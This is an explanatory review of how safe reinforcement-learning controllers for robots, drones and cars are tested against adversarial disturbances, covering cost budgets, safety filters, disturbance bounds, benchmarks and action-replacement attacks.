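# Evaluating Safe Reinforcement-Learning Agents under Adversarial Disturbances

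## Safe reinforcement learning and the adversary it is tested against

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the controller of a robot, drone or car, learns a task by trial and error while avoiding states that its designers have forbidden. Many algorithms now do this well in simulators without disturbances. Adversarial testing checks whether the agent still avoids those states when a second program pushes the robot, alters its commands or falsifies its sensor readings, choosing each disturbance to cause a violation.

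In reinforcement learning, an agent reads the state of its environment at each time step and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to the next state. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network now, and it may be random, giving each action a probability. The cart-pole, an old test problem in control engineering, is an example of this setup. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu et al., 2023) uses a version in which the state consists of the position and speed of a cart and the angle and angular speed of a pole standing on it. The action is a horizontal force on the cart, the reward favours reaching a target position quickly, and the pole must stay within 0.2 radians of upright.

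Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

### Reward, safety cost and the budget

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against relying on penalties for accidents to make such an agent safe, because an agent that faces a penalty of 100 for a collision may still choose the collision if it expects more reward elsewhere. Suppose a shortcut earns 5 extra points per trip and ends in a collision one time in fifty. The penalty then averages 2 points per trip, so the agent still gains an average of 3 points by taking the shortcut. A much larger penalty would make the shortcut a net loss, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, point out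 that excessive punishment can leave an agent too cautious to explore its environment.

The standard alternative keeps two accounts. In a constrained Markov decision process the environment charges a safety cost $c_t \geq 0$ at each step alongside the reward, and the agent has a budget $d$ for the expected total:

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \leq d.$$

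Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over starting states and any randomness in the policy and the environment.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, study what they call tempting problems, in which some policy that exceeds the cost budget earns more reward than the best policy within it. They prove that, for a slightly enlarged class of policies, the optimal policy of such a problem has an expected cost exactly equal to the budget. Intuitively, a policy below the budget could earn a little more reward by incurring more cost. An agent trained perfectly on such a problem therefore has no safety margin, and any disturbance that raises its expected cost puts it over the budget. In practice, training is imperfect and often produces agents whose expected cost is below the budget.

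### Average safety and safety at every step

An agent can keep its average cost within budget and still enter its failure set, the states it must never enter. For example, a warehouse robot's failure set might be a strip of floor along the edge of a loading dock. Each step inside the strip incurs a cost of 1, and the budget is an average of 1 per episode, ignoring discounting. If the robot spends 40 steps in the strip in each of 2 episodes out of 100 and never touches it in the other 98, its average cost is 0.8, which is within the budget. A second robot that spends one step in the strip in every episode has an average cost of 1.0, which also meets the budget, although none of its episodes is safe.

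The stricter requirement drops the average. Write $h(s)$ for a function that is positive inside the failure set and zero or negative elsewhere; the agent must then keep $h(s_t) \leq 0$ at every step $t$. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, stress that the budget version gives no such assurance even at its optimum, since single runs can violate the condition while the average holds. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes both from a chance constraint, which demands that a whole run stay safe with at least a given probability. For the two warehouse robots that probability is about 0.98 and 0, a difference that the average cost hides completely. (The safe-episode rate, the share of test episodes with no violation, estimates it.)

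In theory, a budget of zero rules out violations, because costs are never negative and their average can be zero only if violations have probability zero. In training, however, it works badly. According to Zhang and colleagues, an agent with a budget near zero often either stops improving at its task or exceeds the budget anyway, because an episode of thousands of steps gives it many chances to violate the constraint and the total cost does not identify the bad actions. They consider budgets suitable for quantities that add up, such as energy consumption, and want a constraint at every step for accidents.

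To stay out of the failure set, an agent must also look ahead. A car doing 100 km/h five metres from a wall has not crashed, but no action can prevent the crash. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, call such a state irrecoverable, meaning that it is currently safe but will lead to an unsafe state whatever the agent does. To be safe at every step, an agent must therefore stay within a smaller region from which it can always avoid failure. Disturbances shrink that region further, to what this literature calls a robust invariant set, or robust safe set.

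### Safety filters and fallback policies

Many designers do not leave all this to the learned policy. They add a safety filter, also known as a shield, which checks each proposed action and replaces or corrects it if it looks unsafe. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, break the filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention rule. The monitor computes a safety margin $\Delta(s_t, a_t)$ for the current state and the proposed action. The fallback policy has the sole aim of staying safe or getting back to safety. In the commonest form the intervention rule is a plain switch:

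$$\text{executed action} = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } \Delta(s_t, a_t) > \Delta_{\min} \\ \pi^{\text{safe}}(s_t) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For a vehicle, the margin might be the room left if it started braking now, and the fallback might be to brake. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) builds on this margin and fallback, but below the threshold its filter blends the policy's command with braking instead of switching entirely to braking.

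According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a filter depends on fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can physically carry out, and a fallback for when the computation fails. A falsified sensor reading or an unexpectedly strong push can violate these conditions, so a test ought to cover the policy and its filter together. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this by freezing the complete controller, including any filter that acts after the neural network, and then attacking it.

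The filter can also mask a poorly performing policy. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a study of simulated control tasks, the filter intervened more often as the disturbances grew, but every episode still finished safely, so violation counts alone would have shown no change.

### Why a nominal test is not enough

A nominal test runs the same agent with no disturbance. It is a necessary baseline, but it finds rare failures very slowly. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one failure that occurs with probability $p$ per episode, a tester needs about $3/p$ episodes. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, met this problem at DeepMind with a simulated humanoid trained to stand, which in the median case fell once in 110,000 episodes. To be 95% sure of seeing one fall, they would have needed more than 300,000 random episodes, longer than the whole training run. Of 50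 versions of the humanoid from different points in training, 36 never fell during the random evaluation, so it could not rank those 36.

The adversary found a fall after a median of 33 episodes. It only picked starting poses that looked difficult from the same distribution as before, with no pushes or added noise, so the falls were already possible without it.

The training data are another reason for doubt. An agent that has learned its task spends most of its time in the states the task normally involves. It encounters few states close to failure, and especially few with the combinations of position and speed that a hard push produces, so its neural network has to extrapolate in those states. This applies less to tasks where the highest-reward behaviour is at the safety boundary, such as driving at the speed limit, but those tasks leave little safety margin to begin with.

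Random noise usually would not fill the gap, because random pushes mostly cancel. A hundred unit pushes in one direction add up to 100, whereas a hundred with random signs typically add up to about 10, and the controller corrects for much of that along the way. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) provides some direct evidence that persistence matters. It covers vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movement. At high severity, a steady current consistently reduced their task success more than a gust of equal size did. Because the harm was lost task success, the result applies to safety only by analogy.

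In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a walking controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The controller had been trained under randomised noise and pushes, and had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in real underground terrain. A sequence of small, well-chosen disturbances still made the robot fall on flat ground. The researchers argue that random noise is too untargeted to find such weaknesses, because the tester has to search over whole sequences of disturbances rather than single ones.

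A nominal test shows how close an agent comes to the failure set, but not how much effort it would take to make the agent fail, so neither a large distance nor a small one proves much. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that has almost passed a box. The gap is small, yet only a large disturbance could turn the robot round into the box.

Testing against an adversary is somewhat unfair, since wind and worn sensors do not deliberately cause failures. A failure under attack shows that the agent can fail within the limits set for the adversary, but gives little indication of how often it would fail in service. The value of the test therefore depends heavily on those limits. Shi and colleagues note that applying a force of 10,000 newtons to a 50-kilogram robot would be uninformative, and they set their ranges from field experience.

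### Lowering the reward or causing a violation

Much of the older work on attacking reinforcement learning measured success by how far the reward fell, and the approach is still in use. *Taming the Adversary* (2026), for instance, trains a controller to maintain its performance while a second agent disturbs it. This is a sensible way to train for performance, but it can fail as a test of safety because an agent can do its task badly and remain safe. A walking robot earns most of its reward for matching a commanded speed, so an adversary can ruin its score by slowing it down. Shi and colleagues therefore penalised their adversary for every step on which the robot had not yet failed.

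Liu and colleagues attacked trained policies by slightly falsifying the agent's observations. One existing attack, which seeks the largest change in the agent's choice of action, cut the reward quite effectively but did poorly at raising the safety cost, and on one task it did worse than random noise. They suggest that an agent performing badly may stay away from the dangerous regions.

They then built an attack that maximises the cost and, more surprisingly, one that maximises the reward. In their Car-Run task, a simulated car earns reward for speed and incurs cost for crossing the side boundaries or exceeding a speed limit. With no attack, the policy averaged a reward of 561 and a cost of 0.16 per episode. Under the reward-maximising attack, the reward rose to 625 and the cost to 184. The falsified readings made the car exceed the speed limit, which raised its reward as well as its cost,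 so anyone monitoring only the reward would have seen an improvement.

The attack sometimes lowers the reward too. On the Car-Circle task, where the car must circle within a safe region, the same attack raised the cost from 1.3 to 89 and cut the reward by about a third. But the general finding has held up that a policy that meets its safety objective in a nominal test can violate it under attack with no loss of reward, and Fan and colleagues still start from it in 2026. A safety test therefore needs an adversary designed to cause violations, and it needs to report cost and reward separately.

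### The parts of a test

Every test of a safe reinforcement-learning agent under adversarial disturbances combines a disturbance model, an adversary, a score and a procedure. The disturbance model specifies where disturbances enter and how large or frequent they may be. The adversary is the rule or trained policy that chooses among the allowed disturbances. The score measures safety, recovery or robustness in the resulting episodes. The procedure specifies which agents are tested against which adversary, from which starting states and how many times.

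In the cart-pole experiment of Li, Hu and colleagues, an adversary applies a horizontal force to the cart of up to half the controller's own maximum. The adversary is a neural network trained to push the pole past its angle limit. They run each algorithm with five random seeds, both under attack and undisturbed, and measure constraint violation and reward per episode. Under attack, two established algorithms violated the limit substantially, while the new one, which had trained against an adversary, did not violate it at all. However, the adversary used in the test came from the new algorithm's own training, so the new agent had already trained against it and the other two had not. None of the agents faced an adversary trained specifically to defeat it, which makes the new agent's lack of violations weaker evidence of robustness than it appears.

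## Disturbance models: where a disturbance enters and what limits it

A disturbance model specifies where a disturbance enters the loop between agent and environment, how large it can be and when it can act. In the cart-pole test described above, the disturbance was a horizontal force on the cart, at most half as strong as the controller's own. Changing only the entry point can change the result. For example, a controller that withstands such a force may still let the pole fall if its commands reach the motor a few hundredths of a second late.

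### Where a disturbance enters

A disturbance $d_t$ to the executed action changes the command on its way from the policy to the motors:

$$\tilde a_t = a_t + d_t, \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, \tilde a_t),$$

where $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state. A worn gearbox that delivers 80% of the commanded torque has this effect, and so does an intruder with access to the motor controller. In the extreme case the adversary discards $a_t$ and substitutes an action of its own, which the next section covers. If the agent has a safety filter, the test must specify on which side of the filter the change occurs. The filter can block a bad command that passes through it, but it can only react to a later change one step afterwards, once the robot has moved.

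An observation disturbance leaves the physical state alone and changes what the policy reads:

$$\tilde o_t = o_t + d_t, \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde o_t).$$

A drone whose altimeter reads half a metre too high will fly half a metre too low. The harm depends on how the policy responds to the false reading, so the strongest attacks of this kind use an optimiser to search for the most harmful one. The size of the change is a poor guide to the harm. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot policy that works from camera images. Blur that changed the images by 13% cut the policy's performance to a third of normal, while a brightness change about seven times as large barely reduced it.

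Disturbances can also act on the physics directly:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, d_t).$$

Here $d_t$ may be an external force, such as a crosswind, or a change in a physical property, such as the friction of a wet floor. An external force can have effects that tampering with the motors cannot, because it may act in a direction in which the robot has no motor, as a sideways shove to the torso might.

With a delay of $k$ steps, the motors receive $\tilde a_t = a_{t-k}$, or the policy receives $\tilde o_t = o_{t-k}$. A car at 100 km/h travels 2.2 metres during a delay of 80 milliseconds. Every delayed command is one the policy issued earlier, so a check on the size of commands would not detect the delay. Delay can still be very harmful to a machine that has to balance. In one of the tests by Chen and colleagues, an action delay of 8 to 16 milliseconds reduced the score of a simulated one-legged hopping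 robot by about two-thirds, because late corrections made it fall.

Some benchmarks also corrupt the reward or safety cost that the agent receives. This can impair training, but corrupting these signals while testing a trained policy has no effect because the policy uses neither. Experimenters must still count violations using the true cost.

### Three kinds of bound

The commonest bound limits the size of the disturbance at each step:

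$$\|d_t\| \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The bars stand for a measure of size, and the choice of measure affects how much disturbance a given $\varepsilon$ allows. Many tests cap each component separately, so the same $\varepsilon$ permits a larger total distortion on a machine with more joints. If each of a humanoid's 37 action components is off by 0.1, the combined error has length $0.1\sqrt{37} \approx 0.61$. Units also matter, since an error of 0.1 is small for a speed that ranges over ten metres per second but large for a pole angle that has to stay within 0.2 radians. One remedy is to scale the noise on each sensor reading to that reading's usual spread.

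A second approach limits how often disturbances occur by giving each step a fixed probability $p$ of a disturbance. This suits faults such as lost messages. With $p = 0.05$ and 1,000 steps, an episode has 50 disturbed steps on average, and about one episode in nine contains three in a row. A 5% cap on the attack rate, the share of steps on which the adversary acts, also allows up to 50 disturbed steps, but the adversary can choose when they occur and use all 50 in succession while the robot is off balance. Two tests at 5% can therefore differ greatly in severity.

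The remaining option is to limit the total over the episode:

$$\sum_t \|d_t\| \leq B.$$

A cap on the total disturbance forces the adversary to choose when to push. Its best strategy changes if the cap applies to the sum of the pushes' squares rather than the sum of their sizes. One push of 10 units and a hundred pushes of 1 unit both have a sum of squares of 100, but the hundred small pushes add up to ten times as much, so a cap on the sum of squares favours long, gentle pressure. A total also provides a natural scale for measuring how little disturbance is enough to cause a failure, which a later section discusses.

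A test that limits the total disturbance over an episode usually needs a limit per step as well. In one disturbance that Chen and colleagues apply to the hopping robot, a force of 60 newtons acts on the torso for 12 steps out of every 250. A step lasts 8 milliseconds and an episode up to 1,000 steps, so a full episode has four pushes, an attack rate of 4.8%, and a total impulse (force multiplied by time) of about 23 newton-seconds. A steady force of 2.9 newtons over the whole episode has the same total, and so does a single 2,880-newton blow lasting one step, but these are not comparable tests.

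### Patterns over time

An agent whose policy has memory may be able to adapt to a constant disturbance, such as a motor that has lost a fifth of its strength. One method that Chen and colleagues tested gives a network the last 100 steps so that it can infer a persistent disturbance and compensate for it. A sensor error that the simulator draws once and holds for the episode also counts as constant.

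Intermittent disturbances give the agent time to recover between them. The 60-newton pushes come two seconds apart, so a robot that needs three seconds to regain its balance would still be recovering from the first push when the second arrived. An impulse is a disturbance so brief that the agent cannot respond until it is over. Simulators often represent an impulse as a sudden change in velocity. Chen and colleagues change a walking humanoid's velocity by 1 metre per second in a random direction every five seconds. For a 35-kilogram robot, that is equivalent to a force of 350 newtons for a tenth of a second.

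A growing disturbance starts small and increases. In one test, the hopping robot's motor strength falls steadily from 100% to 80% over 1,000 steps. Such a test can locate the point of failure within a single episode, but only roughly, because the robot reaches each level already affected by the earlier ones.

Heavy-tailed random noise can also add rare, large shocks. Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, for example, a value beyond ten times the scale occurs on about 0.2% of steps, or about twice in a 1,000-step episode, while Gaussian noise practically never produces one. Heavy-tailed noise has no maximum size, so a tester cannot state a bound that the agent withstood, and the shocks arrive at random times. Scheduled pushes and adversaries give the tester more control over size and timing. The benchmarks discussed below mostly use Gaussian or uniform noise for their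 random disturbances.

### Choosing a bound and going beyond it

Actuator limits are the easiest justification for a bound. An adversary that tampers with commands cannot extract more force from a motor than the motor has. For external forces, the same limits serve as a check on whether the test is winnable. Suppose a car can brake at a rate $u$, and a disturbance such as a slope or a slippery patch can cancel up to $d$ of that. From speed $v$ the car needs a distance of

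$$x = \frac{v^2}{2(u - d)}$$

to stop. At 10 metres per second with $u = 5$ metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres without a disturbance, 12.5 metres with $d = 1$ and 50 metres with $d = 4$. With $d = 5$ the brakes achieve nothing, and the robust safe set, from which some policy can always avoid failure, contains no car that is moving towards a wall. Every controller would fail a test at that level, however good it was.

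Measurements from the real machine are better still. For the two-armed robot, Chen and colleagues took an execution delay of 83 milliseconds and a command error of 0.020 radians from hardware logs. Both values match the second of four severity levels, so the test covers both milder and harsher conditions than the real robot's.

Wind is harder to bound, because a limit that covers the worst street corner in a city is far too pessimistic for the rest. Tonkens, Shinde and colleagues (2025), in *From Space to Time*, add a limit on how quickly the wind can change from place to place. If the wind changes by at most $L$ per metre and the drone flies at no more than $M$ metres per second, the wind at the drone changes by at most $LM$ per second. Starting from a measured wind $d_0$, its strength after $\tau$ seconds therefore satisfies

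$$|d(\tau)| \leq \min\{d_{\max},\ |d_0| + LM\tau\}.$$

With $L = 0.5$ and $M = 4$, a wind of 3 metres per second could reach 5 within a second. The safety filter by Tonkens and colleagues accounts for this growth. A simpler filter measures the current wind and looks up a solution computed in advance for a constant wind of that strength. Tonkens and colleagues point out that the simpler filter loses its safety guarantee when the wind varies, because each stored solution assumes that the present limit will continue to hold. Testing such a filter only in constant winds would not reveal this problem, so the test also needs wind that changes as fast as the bound allows.

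When engineers cannot describe a disturbance in physical terms, they can try to learn the set of possible disturbances from data. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) do this for robots that rely on a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of actions from camera images. They warn that too broad a set includes impossible outcomes and makes the robot needlessly cautious. In one example, a simulated car's steering randomly reverses, so a command to turn right may turn it left. Driving straight past an obstacle is safe because reversing a steering command of zero changes nothing. A disturbance set that let the car swerve while driving straight would wrongly rule this action out.

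Their set contains the outcomes close enough to the model's prediction, except those that look unlike anything in the training data. To set the threshold for closeness, they run the model on 1,000 held-out recordings, note the largest prediction error in each, and choose a value that covers 99% of these errors. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that a new run stays within the threshold at every step with at least 99% probability, provided that the run is statistically interchangeable with the recordings. An adversary breaks that condition by seeking out disturbances that were rare in the recordings, so the guarantee applies to ordinary operation but not to an attack.

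The learned set was still useful in simulation. When disturbances could shift the car's position at up to 0.3 metres per second, a filter that planned only for the average outcome failed in 21.8% of runs, while one that planned for the worst outcome in the learned set failed in 2.1%. An alternative that drew ten predictions and planned for the worst of them failed in 3.4%. However, it classed 16% of safe states as unsafe, compared with 2.3% for the learned set.

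No bound covers everything that could happen, so passing a test supports only a conditional claim. If $q$ is the probability that the real disturbance exceeds the bound at some point in an episode, then

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \leq \Pr(\text{violation, disturbance within the bound}) + q.$$

A drone that never fails within the tested wind limit could still fail on up to 0.5% of its flights if the wind exceeds that limit on one flight in 200. The test does not cover those flights, and even a small excess can cause a failure. If the car above starts braking 13 metres from a wall, it stops in time with $d = 1$, but with $d = 2$ it needs 16.7 metres and crashes. Continuing the test past the justified bound, in steps, can therefore show whether violations increase gradually or all at once. These results are worth reporting separately.

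### RobustRLlib

RobustRLlib, released in October 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to standardise disturbance models. It is a library of 17 robust learning methods and 6 standard ones, with a common set of tests. Seven entries specify each disturbance. The source is where the disturbance enters, and the factor is the quantity that changes, such as friction or gravity. The mode is how the disturbance arises, for example at random, by a fixed setting or by an adversarial rule. The magnitude is its size, the resampling rule states whether the simulator redraws it at each step or holds it for the episode, and an optional schedule varies it over time. The seed makes the random draws reproducible. No entry limits the total disturbance over an episode, so an adversary in this scheme cannot hold back part of a fixed total for a critical moment.

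One of the adversarial rules subtracts a small amount from the policy's chosen action, in the direction of that action. With a single motor and a magnitude of 0.10, a command of 0.70 becomes 0.60 and a command of −0.70 becomes −0.60. The rule needs no training, so it takes little compute and is easy to reproduce. But it always weakens the robot's movements, whatever the danger. This is harmful when the robot needs a strong correction to stay upright, but it might make the robot safer when the danger comes from moving too fast.

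A variant with a magnitude of 0.20 acts on the raw command, before the simulator clips it to the permitted range of −1 to 1. If the raw command is 1.5, subtracting 0.20 gives 1.3, which the simulator still clips to 1. The attack then has no effect, so this variant can be weaker than one with a smaller nominal magnitude.

The benchmark covers 273 disturbance configurations: 220 in the main comparison, 44 that examine single sources on the hopping robot, and 9 that combine several sources. Only 16 use an adversarial rule. None uses an adversary trained to cause safety violations, and the scores measure task performance. The headline results are therefore about general robustness and provide only indirect evidence about safety under attack.

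Chen and colleagues' main comparison covers 14 robust methods and 6 standard ones, each with five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition. They score performance on a scale where 0 is usually the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert or a well-trained agent. At the mildest of four severity levels (for example, a 10% change in gravity for the walking robots), the robust methods led by 10.3 points on average. At the harshest (a 40% change), where robustness would have been most useful, their lead was smallest, at 5.1 points, and both groups had lost much of their performance. The lead may have narrowed partly because both groups were closer to the bottom of the scale.

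Chen and colleagues also conclude that the kind of disturbance a method was designed for does not reliably predict where it does best. Among methods that learn by interacting with the simulator, one that trains with randomly varied physical properties came first on delays as well as on the changes in dynamics it was designed for. Another, which trains against falsified observations, came first on both observation and action disturbances. A method that trains against an adversary applying external forces did not come first even on dynamics. These rankings come from a single simulated robot, and the method trained on falsified observations had about 5 million training steps, compared with 1 or 2 million for the others. They are still a good reason to test an agent at every entry point that matters in deployment, regardless of which disturbances it was trained to resist.

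Combined disturbances hurt performance more than any single one. When several sources acted together, the strongest method that learns by interaction and the strongest that learns from fixed data each fell below half of their undisturbed scores.

A separate test measures safety on two simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm opens a drawer under 14 conditions outside the range it trained on, such as lower friction, a heavier cabinet or longer delays. The safety cost rises when the arm's joints go past their limits, and each episode has a budget of 20. DR-PPO, which trains with randomised physics and no safety constraint, opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes but never stayed within the budget. SPiDR-PPO, which adds a cost constraint and an extra penalty where its predictions are uncertain, also opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes and stayed within the budget in 84%.

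DR-PPO was not trained to respect the joint limits, so it would probably have exceeded the budget without any disturbance. The comparison therefore does not show how many violations the disturbances caused. To measure that, a tester also needs each controller's result without disturbances. On a walking humanoid, the two policies with the highest task scores survived only about a quarter of the episodes when their commands arrived late.

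### Robust-Gymnasium and OmniPiano

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used the same general scheme before RobustRLlib. It is a benchmark with more than 60 tasks in which separate modules disturb the observation and reward, the action, and the environment. Any algorithm can act as the adversary. The paper's example is a large language model that receives the robot's state and returns a slightly altered one. On a simulated four-legged robot, this attack lowered the reward more than random noise from the same range did. Noise on every 50th step also did more damage than the same noise on every 100th. Both comparisons measured reward, and the language model's instructions also mentioned reward, not safety.

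Gu and colleagues ran two safe-learning algorithms, CRPO and PCRPO, on a two-legged walker, adding Gaussian noise to its actions or to the safety cost it received. CRPO deteriorated quickly, while PCRPO held up better and sometimes did better with the noise than without it. The experiment is weak evidence about safety under attack, partly because the noise was present throughout training. It therefore tests how well the algorithms learn in noisy conditions, not how a finished agent copes with a new disturbance. The account is also inconsistent, since an appendix describes the noise as acting on the robot's observations and reports that both algorithms lost reward.

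*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar scheme to simulated robot hands that play the piano. It disturbs the actions, observations, reward, gravity, friction between finger and key, and starting position of the hands, each at three levels. Errors in the actions and starting position did the most harm, while gravity and friction mattered less. Chen and colleagues found changes in dynamics the most damaging in both of their combined tests, but one of those tests multiplies the mass of a robot arm's links by anything from 0.03 to 32, whereas *OmniPiano*'s highest setting changes gravity by 1.5 metres per second squared, about 15%. Rankings of entry points depend on the range that the designers chose for each, so they do not carry over between benchmarks without a common justification for those ranges.

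One result from the piano tasks supports the case against relying on reward. With slight observation noise, a pair of policies controlling four hands kept almost the same reward, but their accuracy in pressing the right keys fell from about 0.29 to 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 1. OmniPiano defines safety costs, including for collisions between the hands and excessive motor power, but applies them only in tasks without disturbances, so it does not measure how a disturbance affects safety cost.

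## Replacing the agent's actions with unsafe ones

The harshest way to disturb an agent's actions is to replace some of them with actions chosen by an unsafe policy. For example, a drone flying along a wall might receive three commands in a row to roll towards it before its own policy regains control and has to prevent a crash. Testers usually repeat the test at increasing attack rates, from no actions replaced to all of them, and record how safety declines.

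### Probabilistic replacement and weighted mixing

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, formalised two ways for an adversary to interfere with actions. Write $a_t$ for the agent's action, $\bar a_t$ for the adversary's and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, for the adversary's influence. Under probabilistic replacement, the machine executes one action or the other:

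$$\tilde a_t = \begin{cases} \bar a_t & \text{with probability } \alpha \\ a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha. \end{cases}$$

Under weighted mixing, it executes a blend of both at every step:

$$\tilde a_t = (1-\alpha)\,a_t + \alpha\,\bar a_t.$$

They compare replacement to a sudden push, and mixing to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a robot heavier than its designers assumed.

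Suppose a car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the adversary's action is to accelerate at the same rate, and $\alpha = 0.1$. Under mixing, the car slows at $0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 5 = 4$ metres per second squared on every step. Under replacement, it brakes fully on about nine steps in ten and accelerates on the tenth, which also averages 4. The two tests differ in their spread, which depends on how long each command lasts. Over one second of replacement, the speed lost averages 4 metres per second with a standard deviation of

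$$10\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Delta t} = 3\sqrt{\Delta t},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of a step in seconds. That is about 0.4 metres per second for a controller that issues fifty commands a second, and 1.3 for one that issues five. At high control rates replacement therefore behaves much like mixing, and the same $\alpha$ gives a harsher test on a slow controller.

If actions range from −1 to 1, mixing can also shift a command by at most $2\alpha$, so a robust safe set may exist in which the agent can stay forever. Under replacement, the agent may not be able to stay safe indefinitely. If three replaced steps in a row are always enough to cause a failure, an agent facing $\alpha = 0.1$ will meet such a run in about 59% of 1,000-step episodes, and eventually in an endless one. Results under replacement are therefore failure probabilities, which are hard to interpret without the episode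 length.

Tessler and colleagues treat both forms as games in which the adversary tries to minimise the agent's reward. The agent always has a deterministic optimal policy under replacement, but it may have to randomise under mixing. A mixed action depends on both choices, so an adversary that can predict the agent's action can pick the one that combines worst with it, whereas a replacement action has the same effect whatever the agent chose.

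They aimed to train robust agents, so the adversary interfered during training. They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2 on a simulated hopping robot and chose 0.1, since a larger value gives the adversary more control. Even 0.1 may have been too high for a pole-balancing task, where the agent trained under replacement did worse than an ordinary one. They tested the trained agents by changing the robots' masses and by replacing some actions with random ones, and they measured reward. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) later gave an algorithm that learns the optimal policy under replacement, again in terms of reward, and the number of samples it needs is of the lowest possible order. A safety test based on replacement would need an adversary that tries to cause safety violations.

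### AdvEx-RL: learning to be unsafe first

Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani (2023), in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained such an adversary and used it to build a defence, AdvEx-RL, which leaves the task policy unchanged and adds a safety filter with a fallback policy. The obvious alternative, hardening the agent's own policy by training it under attack, has had mixed results. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) studied attacks that steer an agent to goals chosen by the attacker, and found that hardening cut the attacker's successes by almost half. It also reduced the agents' general performance to some extent, and the policies that it failed to harden remained vulnerable to new adversaries.

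The adversary learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, but it maximises the safety cost and ignores the task. Rahman and colleagues train it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards the policy for acting randomly so that it explores widely. In a navigation task, the adversary learns to drive into walls.

SAC trains a second network alongside the policy, called a critic, which estimates how much cost will follow from an action. Leaving out the bonus for randomness, the adversary's critic estimates

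$$Q^{\text{adv}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \geq 0} \gamma^k c_{t+k} \,\middle|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \text{adversary acts from } t+1\right].$$

The filter uses this number as its alarm and switches to the fallback policy when $Q^{\text{adv}}(s_t,a_t)$ exceeds a threshold.

The alarm is pessimistic because it assumes that the adversary will control every later step. In a task where a violation costs 1 and ends the episode, its value roughly indicates how soon the adversary could cause a violation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is about 0.90 if the adversary could cause a crash in 10 steps and 0.37 if it would need 100. Designers have to choose the threshold separately for each environment. If it is too low, the fallback policy keeps interrupting the task, and if it is too high, the alarm comes too late.

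The fallback policy learns to act differently from the adversary. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two policies is the average of

$$\log \pi^{\text{safe}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi^{\text{adv}}(a \mid s)$$

over the states and actions that the fallback policy encounters. It is large when the fallback policy often chooses actions that the adversary would almost never choose. Being different does not guarantee being safe, however. If a robot in a narrow corridor can crash to the left or to the right and the adversary always goes left, a policy that always goes right is very different and just as bad. Rahman and colleagues therefore add a term that penalises the fallback policy's own expected cost. They also start its practice runs from states reached by the adversary, by the task policy or by random actions, so that it learns to escape from danger as well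 as to avoid it.

The proof that greater divergence from the adversary lowers the probability of a violation assumes that the adversary is optimal and that every state has at least one safe action. The second assumption rules out irrecoverable states, such as a car travelling at 100 km/h five metres from a wall. It may be reasonable for a slow robot in a maze, but it is much less so for a fast vehicle.

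### What happened when the attack rate rose

The main experiments use three simulated navigation tasks, called Maze, Navigation 1 and Navigation 2. The agent has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, walls or boundaries, and a collision ends the episode. Rahman and colleagues compare AdvEx-RL with seven baselines. One is an SAC agent with no safety measures, five train a single policy to act safely (for example, by subtracting a penalty from the reward), and the last, Recovery RL, has a fallback policy of its own.

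The tests replace each agent's actions at a range of attack rates, either with random actions or with actions chosen by an adversarial policy. Rahman and colleagues call the adversarial version the alternative adversarial action attack, after Tessler and colleagues' wording for probabilistic replacement. The main score is the survival fraction, the share of the maximum episode length that an agent completes before its first violation, averaged over 100 test episodes.

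With no disturbance, the baselines had the best possible safety score. Most became substantially less safe as the attack rate rose, and safety declined faster under adversarial replacement than under random replacement. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also found that a trained adversary disturbs an agent more than random actions do. Targeted attacks are also more harmful than random noise when observations are falsified. In one of the tests by Fan and colleagues, adversarially trained agents had a mean safety cost of 0.1 to 15 under random noise and 65 to 72 under a targeted attack of the same maximum size.

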